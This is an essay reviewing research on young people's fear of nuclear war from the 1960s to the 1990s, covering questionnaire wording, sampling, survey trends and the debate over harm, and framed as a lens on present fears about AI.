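# Studies of young people's fear of nuclear war in the 1980s, and what they suggest about fear of AI

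## Why researchers began asking children about nuclear war

In the late 1970s and the 1980s, psychiatrists and psychologists in North America, Europe and the Soviet Union asked tens of thousands of children and adolescents whether they worried about nuclear war, whether they expected it, and how the prospect of it affected their plans. Many said they were worried, and the researchers and their critics disagreed, sometimes bitterly, about what the answers meant. Some held that the arms race was already damaging a generation. Others replied that the researchers, many of whom campaigned against nuclear weapons, were reading their own fears into the children's answers. The dispute is worth revisiting now that there are public warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans, because the nuclear studies record how young people responded the last time adults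 told them that everyone might die.

### Civil defence, Berlin and Cuba

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, and in the 1950s both superpowers built hydrogen bombs and missiles that could carry them between continents. The American government responded with civil defence, which meant preparing ordinary people to survive an attack. The historian Paul Boyer (1984) recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* how evacuation plans, sirens and school air-raid drills became familiar in American life. Bert the Turtle was the hero of a cartoon film for children, *Duck and Cover*, and of a 1951 comic book. Cartoons of this kind advised a child in the park to shelter under a picnic blanket, and compared radiation burns to sunburn.

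Psychiatrists took part in this effort to keep the public calm. In 1956 the National Security Council and the civil defence agency convened a panel to judge whether Americans would support policies that risked nuclear war. According to *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1987), the panel recommended a national programme of "calm deliberation", with fewer images of disaster. It feared that people who dwelt on annihilation would want to avoid nuclear war whatever the consequences, and would stop supporting such policies. Little came of the programme. The panel treated fear of the bomb as an obstacle to policy, and none of its members proposed that the fear might be a reason to change the policy.

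Several events gave Americans reason to fear nuclear weapons. American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific, and by 1959 radioactive strontium-90 from nuclear explosions was appearing in wheat and milk. In the summer of 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy gave an alarming televised speech on the danger of war, and his administration then distributed thirty-five million copies of a civil defence booklet. In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to war for several days. During these years, two psychologists, Sibylle Escalona and Milton Schwebel, gave children the first questionnaires about nuclear war.

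### The quiet years and psychic numbing

Public fear then fell quickly. In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty under which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their nuclear tests underground. According to Boyer, the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965, and the subject soon dropped off the list. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only twenty-five came. Meanwhile, the number of weapons grew, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it.

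Lifton's explanation for this indifference shaped much of the later research on children. From interviews with Hiroshima survivors, he developed the idea of *psychic numbing*, a shutting down of feeling in the face of mass death, which had allowed the survivors to carry on. He then applied it to people who had never seen a nuclear explosion. He argued that most people can bear the thought of their own death because something of them will outlast it, such as their children, their work or the natural world. Nuclear war threatens all of these at once, and in his view people who cannot face such a loss deaden their feelings about what they know and carry on with their lives. In Carroll and Lifton's published conversation of 2022, he defined psychic numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel".

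Boyer found the idea of numbing suggestive but thought it explained too little. If people always respond to the bomb by going numb, that cannot explain why the public was frightened in 1962, indifferent in 1972 and frightened again in 1982. He looked for causes that had changed. Treaties gave an impression of progress. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television and no fallout in the milk. Hopeful publicity for nuclear power drew attention away from the danger, and strategy passed to a small circle of specialists whose vocabulary kept the public at a distance. If Boyer is right, the amount of fear young people report in surveys depends heavily on how visible the threat is at the time, and two surveys a few years apart may give quite different results even though the danger has hardly changed.

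Psychic numbing is also a weak guide to evidence because a researcher who accepts it can count both frightened and untroubled children as proof that the bomb does harm, since calm may be numbness. An opinion article in The Harvard Crimson (1984) criticized this reasoning in the literature on children. The idea may still be true of some people, but a child's answer of "not worried" on a questionnaire cannot establish it without some independent sign of suppressed feeling.

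### The revival of fear, 1979 to 1983

Several things brought the subject back at the end of the 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* points to alarm about contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups for other work, and worsening relations between the superpowers. In December 1979 NATO, the Western military alliance, decided to station American Pershing and cruise missiles in Western Europe, and the first arrived in late 1983. Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, did little about arms control in his first term and put money into new weapons.

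The opposition grew just as quickly. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote "A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", the founding text of the nuclear freeze movement, which called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to an extract from a history of the movement published by Macmillan, Forsberg wanted the text to break through the experts' intimidating command of the subject, an obstacle close to the last of Boyer's explanations for the quiet years. In *The Fate of the Earth*, which first appeared in The New Yorker, Jonathan Schell (1982) warned a wide readership that nuclear war could extinguish the human species. Films, songs and novels about nuclear war followed in what Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, called a tidal wave. He also judged that Reagan undercut the freeze campaign in 1983 by proposing a defence against missiles,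 which the press soon named "Star Wars".

### The researchers

Research on children and nuclear war rose and fell with public fear. Most of it dates from the early 1960s or after 1980, as William Beardslee observed in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986). He helped revive the research. In 1977 the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear developments, and he and John Mack, both psychiatrists at Harvard Medical School, went on to give questionnaires to more than a thousand school students. They wanted to find out whether nuclear war was an issue for the young at all.

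Many who took up the question also worked against the arms race. Eric Chivian, who later compared Soviet and American children, was one of six physicians who met in Geneva in December 1980 to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. According to its own history, the organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize five years later. Lifton belonged to the same movement. In Britain, the psychoanalyst Hanna Segal urged her colleagues in 1985 to speak out about nuclear weapons. *Splitting Atomic Minds* (Proctor, 2024) describes how she tried to keep her politics out of the consulting room while declaring them in public.

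The physicians' main argument was that a nuclear war would destroy the hospitals and kill the doctors, leaving medicine with almost nothing to offer the survivors, so prevention was the only treatment. Psychiatrists could add that if children were already losing sleep or giving up on the future, the weapons were doing damage without being fired. The Harvard Crimson's *Arms and the Mind* reported a version of this second argument in March 1982, with Mack and the task force's survey as its evidence.

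The researchers' commitments do not make their results wrong, but they make it important to know how each team chose its schools and worded its questions. Critics would soon charge that adults were putting their own politics into children's mouths. Beardslee conceded that the political quarrel over nuclear weapons made it hard for investigators to stay detached. Jerald Bachman's work at the University of Michigan offers a partial check because it had a different purpose. He reported on nuclear fears as part of a study of how adolescents saw the military and the draft, using large yearly surveys that covered many other subjects.

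### Children as witnesses

On 20 September 1983 the House Select Committee on Children, Youth, and Families held a hearing titled *Children's fears of war*, which it published in 1984. Three young people spoke. Jessica Fiedler, who was eleven, said, "A lot of kids are scared they might not have a future." Ursell Austin, sixteen, said she thought about the bomb nearly every day and wondered whether to have children. Mack then presented survey figures to show that such fears were not unusual. *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears* (Mirga, 1983) reported that the committee's Republicans objected to the hearing as political, and that one of them, Thomas Bliley of Virginia, blamed classroom materials for keeping children awake.

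Rebecca Onion argues in The Appendix's *Honey, You're Scaring the Kids* that a hearing like this would have been strange in the 1950s. Children already feared the bomb then, and psychologists studied their fears, but the concern did not lead to political action. In the 1980s, adults began to acknowledge these fears in public and use them to criticize the government. Onion connects this change to an earlier one in advice to parents. Victorian advisers told parents to let children master fear as a test of character, while twentieth-century advisers told them to prevent it, so a frightened child came to mean that an adult had failed. Because adults had built the weapon that children feared, the blame could easily extend from parents to politicians. Trust in leaders had also declined. The columnist Ellen Goodman wrote at the time that her generation had handed its nuclear fears to those in charge,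 and that people now saw those leaders as "not careful enough".

Onion's contrast needs qualifying, because children did appear in the earlier protest against nuclear tests. A well-known advertisement by SANE, the main American group in that campaign, showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking down at a small girl, above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." But the advertisement also sharpens the contrast, because the worry is the doctor's and the danger to the girl is fallout in her body. By 1983 children were speaking for themselves, and the danger included what was going on in their minds.

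The historian Dick van Lente notes in *Children, adults and nuclear fear, 1945-1985* (2023) that conversations between adults and children about nuclear war left hardly any trace. Historians therefore have little evidence of how families handled the subject and rely on what psychiatrists, doctors and educators published. This makes it especially important to be exact about what those experts measured.

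### Worry, likelihood and the wording of questions

*Worry* is what people report when asked about their concerns, and reporting it is not a clinical symptom. The Michigan team, for example, asked high school seniors how often they worried about the chance of nuclear war. *Anxiety* is distress that a researcher has measured with a tested scale or a clinician has diagnosed. The Finnish study *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* measured how often adolescents feared nuclear war separately from their general disposition to anxiety.

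*Perceived likelihood* is how probable a person thinks the catastrophe is. People who think it likely may still worry little about it. Adults in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, but the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and concluded that the typical adult seldom worried about it. Survivalists, who stocked shelters and food, thought war fairly likely but reported little worry, apparently because they expected to survive it.

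The wording of a question can raise or lower the amount of fear a survey finds. With an *unprompted question*, the researcher asks about fears in general without mentioning nuclear war. Tytti Solantaus and colleagues in Finland, for example, asked adolescents to write down their three main fears. A *prompted question* names the threat. Mack and Beardslee asked students how the threat of nuclear war had affected them, in a questionnaire only about nuclear matters. Beardslee later acknowledged that the students knew what the investigators were looking for and may have answered accordingly. An *embedded question* names the threat in a list of other worries. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor, in California, had adolescents rate twenty worries, from bad grades to the death of a parent. The list hides the researcher's purpose but still reminds children of a danger they might not otherwise have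 thought of. An unprompted question can miss a fear of war, because a child who has it may write down a more personal worry instead.

A *cross-sectional study* measures everything at once. In Toronto in 1984, a team used a single questionnaire to record students' fear of war and their sense of political influence, so it could find a link between the two but could not tell which came first. A *follow-up study* returns to the same people later, as the Finnish researchers did after five years. This shows which came first, but an unmeasured cause may still have produced both the early fear and the later trouble.

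A *sense of efficacy* is the belief that one's own or collective action can help prevent the catastrophe. Fiske found it in antinuclear activists, who believed that citizens working together could make war less likely. *Fatalism* is the belief that the catastrophe will come whatever anyone does. Fatalists often plan less for the future, and Mack told the House committee that some Boston teenagers had adopted an attitude of "live for now". But fatalism does not always lead to self-indulgence. Fiske's review includes a group of "altruistic fatalists", who thought war was quite possible and could not be prevented, and who resolved to work for the good of humanity in the meantime.

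With these instruments, the researchers set out to answer three questions. The first was how many young people feared nuclear war and how that fear compared with their fears about family, school and work. The second was whether the fear harmed them. Beardslee acknowledged in 1986 that no study had yet shown serious psychological damage, and that no one had done a large study of the question. The third was whether the fear led young people to act against the weapons or to give up.

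## The first questionnaires, 1961 to 1980

### Two surveys in the years of crisis

In the spring of 1962 Sibylle Escalona and some colleagues in New York, who called themselves the Committee on Children, began work on a questionnaire. It was meant to find out, without mentioning the nuclear danger, whether that danger affected what children expected of the future. One question began, "Think about the world as it may be about 10 years from now" (Escalona, 1964, *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*). The children wrote down how it might differ from today and how they would like it to differ. Another question asked for three wishes. These questions were unprompted, but they asked about the future rather than about fears.

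The committee planned to survey children in many parts of the country, but Escalona's article covers only the trials. Between the summer of 1962 and February 1963, 311 children aged 10 to 17 in and around New York City each answered one of four versions of the questionnaire. About a third lived in very poor neighbourhoods, a third came from the lower and middle ranks of the middle class, and the rest attended private schools that served well-off, intellectual families. Much of what they wrote was cheerful, and they looked forward to flying cars, robots and cures for fatal diseases. But 218, or 70 percent, mentioned war or peace. One twelve-year-old began with trips to the moon and ended with "Maybe there will be no such thing as a world."

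That 70 percent includes children who wrote mainly about how peace might come. Of those who mentioned war, 35 percent, or about a quarter of the whole sample, thought a destructive war very possible, and some thought it certain. Later readers overstated the result. Dawn Schell (1986) wrote in a review of this literature, *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety*, that the children who pictured a war saw it destroying the world completely. The wording of the question also encouraged answers about war and peace, since a child who is asked to imagine "the world" is more likely to write about nations than about bad marks or a sick grandparent. And some of the children answered in October and November 1962, when the Cuban crisis was in the news. But the crisis doesn't explain all the answers about war and peace, since just before it began an eleven-year-old was already wishing that Kennedy and Castro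 would become good friends.

Richer children mentioned war more often. The share who did so rose from 39 percent among the poorest, excluding a small group from Harlem who were the gloomiest children in the study, to 62 percent in the lower middle class, 77 percent in the middle class and 100 percent in the richest group. Escalona thought that poor children had so many immediate troubles, such as gangs, schoolwork and the need for a job, that they had less "room" for distant ones. She also noted that they wrote less fluently, and children who write less mention fewer subjects. When poor children did mention war, they were at least as pessimistic as the others. Escalona warned that her sample supported no general conclusions, even about New York City.

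Milton Schwebel asked about war directly. According to Dawn Schell, he put three questions to more than 3,000 students, from third-graders to first-year undergraduates: "Do I think there is going to be a war?", "Do I care? Why?" and "What do I think of fallout shelters?" Almost half expected a war in their lifetime and feared a nuclear disaster. Schwebel collected the answers between the aftermath of the Berlin crisis and the start of the Cuban one, when many adults would have said the same. Children could also tell from the question about shelters that he meant nuclear war.

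He also found, as later researchers would, that the students who knew most about what nuclear weapons do were more likely to say they were afraid, but also more hopeful about peace. Knowledge may have produced both the fear and the hope. It is just as possible that the well-informed students came from families who followed politics and believed they had some say in it.

### Adults as models

Escalona was less concerned with how many children were afraid than with how the nuclear threat affected their growing up. Fear during crises seemed to her less dangerous than constant uncertainty about whether mankind had a future. She reasoned that school-age children learn to be adults by identifying with the adults around them, and that they take on faults as well as strengths. No adult could honestly promise them a liveable future. Escalona thought that when the subject was the bomb, children mostly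 saw adults being evasive or listless, with fear and fatalism underneath. Some saw open despair, and others heard that the way to stay alive was to destroy the enemy first. They rarely saw someone face the problem and act on it without being sure of success.

For adolescents she added a second step, drawing on Erik Erikson's account of how young people form an identity. Teenagers have always found adults hypocritical, but they usually come to terms with the adult world because it offers them work, love and things worth learning. If the future looks disastrous, these prospects do less to draw them out of childhood, and the bomb seems to confirm their worst suspicions about adults.

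Escalona's theory does not predict that every child will suffer. She had seen some young people ally themselves with adults who took a firm stand for peace, and she thought they could build an identity around the cause. The damage would then depend on how adults behaved, which a researcher could test by comparing equally worried children whose parents had responded to the threat in different ways. Escalona did not make this comparison, and her questionnaire did not measure children's development. She had reached her conviction from earlier observations and said she was offering facts and ideas in support of it. Few of the children seem to have learned the hatred she feared adults were teaching, since only 11 of the 311 blamed communism or its leaders.

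Wrightsman (1964), as summarised by Dawn Schell, found that parents who worried a lot about war tended to have children who did too. Children also worried more in homes where the family often discussed nuclear war. These findings fit Escalona's view that children pick up what adults feel, but they do not show that talking made children worry, because parents may talk more with a child who is already worried. The same year, Elder reviewed the evidence, found little support for the belief that the threat seriously affected children, and asked for more data. According to Schell, no one collected any systematically for another fourteen years.

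### The task force questionnaire

The gap ended in 1978, when William Beardslee and John Mack, working for the American Psychiatric Association's task force, gave a questionnaire to high school students in the Boston area. They questioned two more samples, in 1979 and 1980, bringing the total to 1,143 students at public and private schools in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore. The 1978 students wrote short essays, while the later ones chose from fixed answers, which the researchers could count.

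The study's most quoted passages come from the essays. Asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, one student wrote of "the world's final demise, final kind of holocaust", and another wrote "Stars, planets, space, darkness". A third, asked about the effect of the threat of nuclear war, answered that it had shown "how stupid some adults can be", which is close to the disillusionment that Escalona had predicted. But Beardslee chose these answers because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how many students wrote similar things.

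The fixed-choice answers were less dramatic. Across the three samples, about 40 percent said they had become aware of the nuclear threat by the age of 12, mostly through the media or school classes and seldom by talking with parents or friends. In the 1980 sample, most thought a nuclear war possible, and a substantial minority thought it likely. Beardslee and Mack found no common political opinion among the students, and very few had taken an active position. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that campaigning teachers had coached them, since coached pupils would probably have agreed more. Like Escalona's results, these were later exaggerated. Dawn Schell reported that over half of the pupils thought a nuclear war likely, while the researchers' own summary of the 1980 answers said only a substantial minority did.

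These figures do not come from a probability sample. The researchers looked for urban and suburban schools and had every pupil in a chosen class fill in the form, so the sample did not favor the most worried, as it might have if pupils had volunteered. But the schools did not represent any known population, and because the form changed from essays to fixed answers, the results from the three years cannot show a trend. When Mack told Congress in 1983 that worry had risen since 1975, he needed other people's surveys to support the claim.

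The larger problem is that the questionnaire asked only about nuclear matters, which made its purpose obvious. Some pupils will have tried to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and others will have thought hard about nuclear war for the first time that month because they were asked about it. The wording also encouraged pupils to report effects. The question "What effects has the threat of nuclear war had on you?" assumes that there were some, so a student who had noticed none had to reject the premise to say so. And because the questionnaire didn't ask about other worries, a pupil who was mildly concerned about nuclear war and terrified of failing mathematics would look the same as one who thought about little besides nuclear war.

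Two later surveys suggest what such cues can do. Blackwell and Gessner surveyed teenagers in the American South in 1983, and their questionnaire opened with two paragraphs on the growing concern about the nuclear age. Harvey, Howell and Colthorpe (1985), in *Canadian Adolescents' Concerns in the Nuclear Age*, based their questions on that survey but dropped the introduction, and gave them to 133 students on Vancouver Island. Forty percent of the American teenagers feared nuclear war "greatly", compared with 24 percent of the Canadians. In both groups, though, about four in five feared it at least moderately, and 16 percent did not fear it at all. If the introduction caused the difference, it made moderate fear stronger but frightened hardly anyone who was not already afraid. The samples came from different countries, however, so the introduction may not be the cause. Both questionnaires were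 entirely about nuclear matters, so the comparison can't show how much fear that focus adds.

Repeating the questionnaire could not remove the problem either. Hargraves gave versions of it to more than 700 pupils in Burnaby, British Columbia, in 1984, and 88 percent of the younger ones said the thought of nuclear war frightened them at least sometimes. In the United States, Educators for Social Responsibility, a group that promoted teaching about nuclear war, handed out thousands of similar forms to high school students in 1982, and a senior at a Massachusetts high school collected answers from 950 schoolmates. The Harvard Crimson described these surveys as echoing the task force. The results did agree, but because the surveys shared the same flaw, their agreement does not show that the task force was right. Goldenring and Doctor used embedded questions to avoid this flaw.

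### What the researchers admitted and what they said

In *Adolescents and the threat of nuclear war*, Beardslee and Mack (1983) discussed how hard it was to establish any effect of the threat on children. In a passage that *The Harvard Crimson* quoted, they conceded that their format could not show how much the issue mattered to young people compared with other social problems, or how opinion varied across the country. Mack urged caution when the *Crimson* interviewed him in 1984, and by 1986 Beardslee was calling the results "preliminary and hypothesis generating".

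They wrote quite differently in an article on the task force's work, where they took the shortage of research on young people's feelings as a sign that adults had made "a kind of compact with ourselves not to know". They suspected that the implications of what adults were doing to children's emotional development were "so horrifying that we would prefer to remain ignorant". Here they assumed the harm that their questionnaire could not detect. Beardslee himself later gave more ordinary explanations for the shortage, saying that researchers had little money for the subject and no earlier field of study to copy.

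Mack went furthest in his public statements. In March 1982 he told The Harvard Crimson that the arms race produced "sadness, bitterness, helplessness" in children. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* quotes him as saying that recent studies "demonstrate" that the threat has had a "significantly adverse impact" on young people's emotional lives. By the researchers' own account, the studies did not demonstrate this. The task force did establish that many American teenagers in 1980, when asked about nuclear war, took it seriously and had heard little about it at home. Even the report's main conclusion was milder than Mack's public remarks, describing the strongest finding as "a general unquiet or uneasiness about the future".

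### Thirty-one interviews in Boston

Researchers could not ask students what they meant by their answers on a questionnaire, so in 1982 Beardslee and Mack, with Lisa Goodman and Roberta Snow, interviewed 31 teenagers aged 14 to 19 in the Boston area. Snow led the Boston programme of Educators for Social Responsibility. The researchers interviewed each teenager once and did not choose them for their opinions on nuclear weapons.

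All 31 said nuclear weapons affected their lives every day. Almost all thought a nuclear war was highly likely in their lifetime, and at least half described constant worry. A few had decided not to have children, and some planned to move away from the cities. One spoke of "this kind of emptiness, this kind of hollowness". Most nevertheless opposed unilateral disarmament and thought some nuclear weapons were necessary as things stood, although the weapons did not make them feel safe. A questionnaire with fixed answers would not have shown that they held these views together.

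The interviewers also noticed that teenagers could expect no future and still plan for one. Dawn Schell attributes this to most of the group, but *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children* (Richter, 1987) quotes the study as saying that "some" lived on two different planes. Horst Richter was a psychoanalyst who chaired the West German branch of the physicians' movement against nuclear war. He presented the interviews as further proof that fear was widespread, but they covered only thirty-one teenagers from one city and cannot prove that.

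The teenagers' unanimity is a reason for caution, because teenagers seldom all agree and these were answering an adult who had come to talk about nuclear weapons. A single conversation also gives the interviewer no way to check what a teenager says about daily life, for example by asking again in a month, talking to the parents or watching whether the worry changes what the teenager does. For a rough comparison, Beardslee reports that Offer and colleagues asked 356 high school juniors in Chicago in 1983 and 1984 a general question about the problems facing the world, and about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy.

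## Yearly surveys of American high school seniors

The figures that Mack took to Congress in 1983 came from the University of Michigan, where Jerald Bachman and his colleagues had surveyed a new class of high school seniors every year since 1975. Their project, Monitoring the Future, is mainly about drug use, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse has funded it for five decades (Monitoring the Future, 2024). Only a few lines of the questionnaire concerned nuclear war, and the team wrote them before the freeze movement began. The team used the same wording each spring, so changes in the answers can't be due to changes in the questions.

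The sample was far better than the task force's. The researchers randomly chose areas of the country, then schools in those areas, then students in those schools. For the classes of 1976 to 1982, this gave them about 130 public and private schools in 48 states and between 16,662 and 18,924 seniors a year. They reached 77 to 85 percent of the students in the classes they had selected. This is a probability sample, so the results hold for American seniors in general, but they do not cover dropouts or the younger children whom Escalona and Mack also questioned. Because the survey questioned a different class each year, it can show that seniors in 1982 worried more than seniors in 1976 had, but not that any one person had become more worried.

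### The two questions

Nuclear war first came up in a list of national problems. The question began, "Of all the problems facing the nation today ..." The items included "chance of nuclear war", crime, pollution, drug abuse and race relations, and students marked never, seldom, sometimes or often for each. This is an embedded question, but it covers only the nation's problems, so students did not rate nuclear war alongside personal worries such as a sick parent or a failed exam.

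Students also marked how far they agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation will probably be the fate of all mankind" and that this would happen "within my lifetime". The item measures how likely students thought annihilation was. Students who expected a nuclear war but thought some people would survive it had to disagree. The item also covered biological annihilation, so a student who feared a man-made plague could agree without thinking of nuclear war.

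Beardslee reports Bachman's results for seven classes. Among boys, the share who worried often about nuclear war rose from 7.2 percent in 1976 to 31.2 percent in 1982, and the share who never worried fell from 19.9 to 4.6 percent. Girls' answers changed in much the same way. Agreement with the annihilation statement rose from 23.1 to 35.3 percent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 percent among girls. Black seniors and those not planning on college were gloomier than the rest, which matters to the later dispute over Robert Coles's interviews. Slightly more than 15 percent of the 1982 seniors disagreed with the statement, so roughly half must have given an answer in between. Most seniors agreed that "The human race has come through tough times before and will do so again."

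### A fourfold rise, or 24 points

According to Mirga, Mack told the House committee that the share of seniors who worried often had risen fourfold between 1975 and 1982, and that agreement with the annihilation statement had risen by 61 percent. The fourfold figure was fair, since the share of boys who worried often rose from 7.2 percent in 1976 to 31.2 percent in 1982, a 4.3-fold increase. That is a rise of 24 percentage points, and about 69 in a hundred boys still did not worry often in 1982.

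The ratio Mack reported is large partly because the share started small. If the share had risen by the same 24 points from 30 percent, it would not even have doubled. The starting date matters too, because the Michigan series begins in the quiet years that Boyer described. Nobody asked seniors the same question in 1962, so the figures cannot show whether the worry of 1982 was new or had returned.

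The 61 percent figure is the relative increase in the share of seniors who expected the end of mankind, which rose from about 22 percent in 1976 to about 36 percent. Someone at the hearing who caught only the number and the word "annihilation" could have thought that most seniors expected it.

Mack wanted to show that fears like the young witnesses' were common, but a rate of growth couldn't show that either, since a rare fear can quadruple and still be rare. The level was better evidence, and it was strong enough, since nearly a third of boys worried often about nuclear war. Mack also mentioned that the researchers had questioned about 17,500 seniors, but probably only a few thousand of them answered these questions. *Monitoring the Future* (Miech, Johnston and Patrick, 2024) describes how the present team assigns students to questionnaires at random, and the published counts for the nuclear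 item from 1984 onwards run from about 2,500 to 3,400 a year. Samples of that size are still large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a change of 24 points.

### Concern and despair

Diamond and Bachman (1986), in *High school seniors and the nuclear threat, 1975-1984*, found that nuclear *concern* and nuclear *despair* were almost unrelated among students, even though worry and the expectation of annihilation had risen together. They measured concern mainly by how often a student worried about nuclear war. By their definition, quoted in Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), a student high in despair thought annihilation likely and also doubted that the human race would survive.

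Concern and despair were also linked to different attitudes and behavior. Seniors high in concern took more interest in government and other social problems, were readier to take part in politics and had a stronger sense of efficacy. They also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so concern was not limited to supporters of the peace movement. Seniors high in despair took little interest in government, distrusted many political institutions and were more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, a paper on the same surveys, also links despair to low self-esteem, acting out and several signs of poor mental health. It concludes that researchers' use of the term "nuclear anxiety" combined concern and despair, and so could not support reliable claims about politics or mental health.

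The results on drug use conflict. Fiske cites Newcomb's finding that people with more nuclear anxiety were more likely to use drugs and to have low self-esteem. But Beardslee reports that in Offer's Chicago study, the juniors who raised nuclear issues in answer to a general question were no different from their classmates in drug abuse, delinquency or ability to cope. The results may differ because Newcomb's measure mixed despair with concern, while Offer's open question drew out mainly concern.

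All these links are cross-sectional. Expecting annihilation may make teenagers miserable, but those who are already miserable may also agree with any gloomy statement on a form. The second explanation is quite plausible here because half of the despair measure, the item about the human race coming through, doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Despair may therefore partly reflect general pessimism. Even so, the distinction between worry and despair weakens the simplest version of the campaigners' case, that frequent worry was itself harmful. In the best sample available, the students who worried most about nuclear war were politically engaged, and the signs of trouble were associated with despair instead.

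The change over time is harder to interpret. Diamond and Bachman concluded that young people had not become fatalistic over the decade but had retreated to the view that nuclear war was not an imminent problem. This seems at odds with the growing share who expected annihilation in their lifetime, though an eighteen-year-old could expect it eventually without thinking it imminent. Diamond and Bachman argued from their conclusion that anyone hoping to change public attitudes should stress how soon a war might come more than how terrible it would be. Bachman's independence was therefore limited, because by 1986 he too was asking how people's thinking would have to change before nuclear policy could.

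The same surveys give some idea of whether fear had changed young people's plans. According to *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors*, most seniors in the classes of 1975 to 1984 still planned and hoped for marriage, children and a comfortable living, although the later classes worried more about reaching those goals and put more weight on job security and income. Gallup asked about nuclear war's influence more directly in the spring of 1984. In a national sample of 514 teenagers, 49 percent said the possibility of nuclear war had influenced their plans for the future, with 25 percent calling the influence serious. Like the task force's question about effects, this one prompted people to look for an influence. The Michigan answers about marriage and children are better evidence of what seniors intended, though looking only at what most seniors planned could easily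 obscure a minority who had decided against having families.

### The decline after 1986

For the later years, the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* gives the share of seniors who worried "often" or "sometimes" about each of five problems from the list of eleven. These figures aren't directly comparable with Bachman's earlier percentages, which count only "often".

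| Class of | Nuclear war | Crime and violence | Economic problems | Pollution | Race relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 43.1 |
| 1987 | 58.3 | 81.9 | 55.6 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| 1990 | 45.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 57.1 |
| 1993 | 28.8 | 90.8 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| 1996 | 21.6 | 90.1 | 57.9 | 62.9 | 70.7 |

In 1984 only crime worried more seniors than nuclear war did. Worry about nuclear war stayed high until 1986, when it was at 69.1 percent, and then fell almost every year. By 1996 it ranked tenth of the eleven problems, just above energy shortages. Worry about race relations rose by more than 27 points between 1984 and 1996, so seniors had not stopped worrying in general.

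Adults changed in the same direction. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans thought a world war within ten years was at least 50 percent likely, and by 1989 only 29 percent did, according to Gallup figures in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Researchers lost interest too. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) name a 1992 article by Schatz and Fiske among the last major reviews of the subject. Almost nobody studied it between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*.

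### Events, news or wording

Wording can't explain the rise or the fall in the Michigan answers, but it may explain why polls taken only a couple of years apart gave such different results. In Gallup's 1984 poll, 51 percent of teenagers thought it somewhat likely that a nuclear war would start in their lifetime and 15 percent thought it very likely. The total, 66 percent, was almost twice the share of seniors who had agreed two years earlier that mankind would probably be annihilated, probably because many teenagers expected a war that some people would survive. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey, shows the same pattern within one group. Half expected a major nuclear blast, a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a blast.

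The figure falls further when people have to choose a single problem. Powell collected polls of American adults from early December 1983 in which 60 percent said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war, but only 18 percent named it as the country's main concern, while 52 percent named the economy.

The Michigan trend fits events well. Worry rose as relations between the superpowers got worse, and the largest one-year fall, nearly 11 points, came between the springs of 1986 and 1987, after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to meet but before they signed their treaty on medium-range missiles. Worry fell another 8 points between the springs before and after the Soviet Union broke up. The number of weapons matches the trend much less well, as was also true in the quiet years. Seniors seem to have judged the danger by how hostile the two governments looked, which is a reasonable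 approach for a seventeen-year-old.

Teenagers learned of summits and crises from the news, so the effect of coverage is hard to separate from the effect of events. The closest thing to a test comes from the autumn of 1983, and it covers only adults. Powell traced a question that Time magazine's pollsters repeated that year. In June, 51 percent worried a lot about nuclear war. In late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, 59 percent did. In December, 60 percent did, after a huge audience had watched the television film *The Day After* and the astronomer Carl Sagan had publicised the theory that a nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet. Worry rose 8 points after a real confrontation, but only 1 point after vivid coverage without one. Powell suggests that the public may already have been about as worried as it was going to get, and three polls cannot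 settle the matter, but the timing counts against the idea that the media could raise worry whenever they chose.

Later surveys asked different questions of different kinds of respondents. *Teen Views on War, Military Service* (Lyons, 2003) reports that 66 percent of American teenagers thought a nuclear war at least somewhat likely, exactly the 1984 total. Gallup ran this poll in the weeks before the invasion of Iraq, using an online panel that did not exist in 1984. It would be odd for the totals to match if the teenagers were thinking of the Soviet Union, which had been gone for eleven years. Some of them probably had terrorists or a smaller country in mind, because the phrase "a nuclear war" doesn't specify who fights it.

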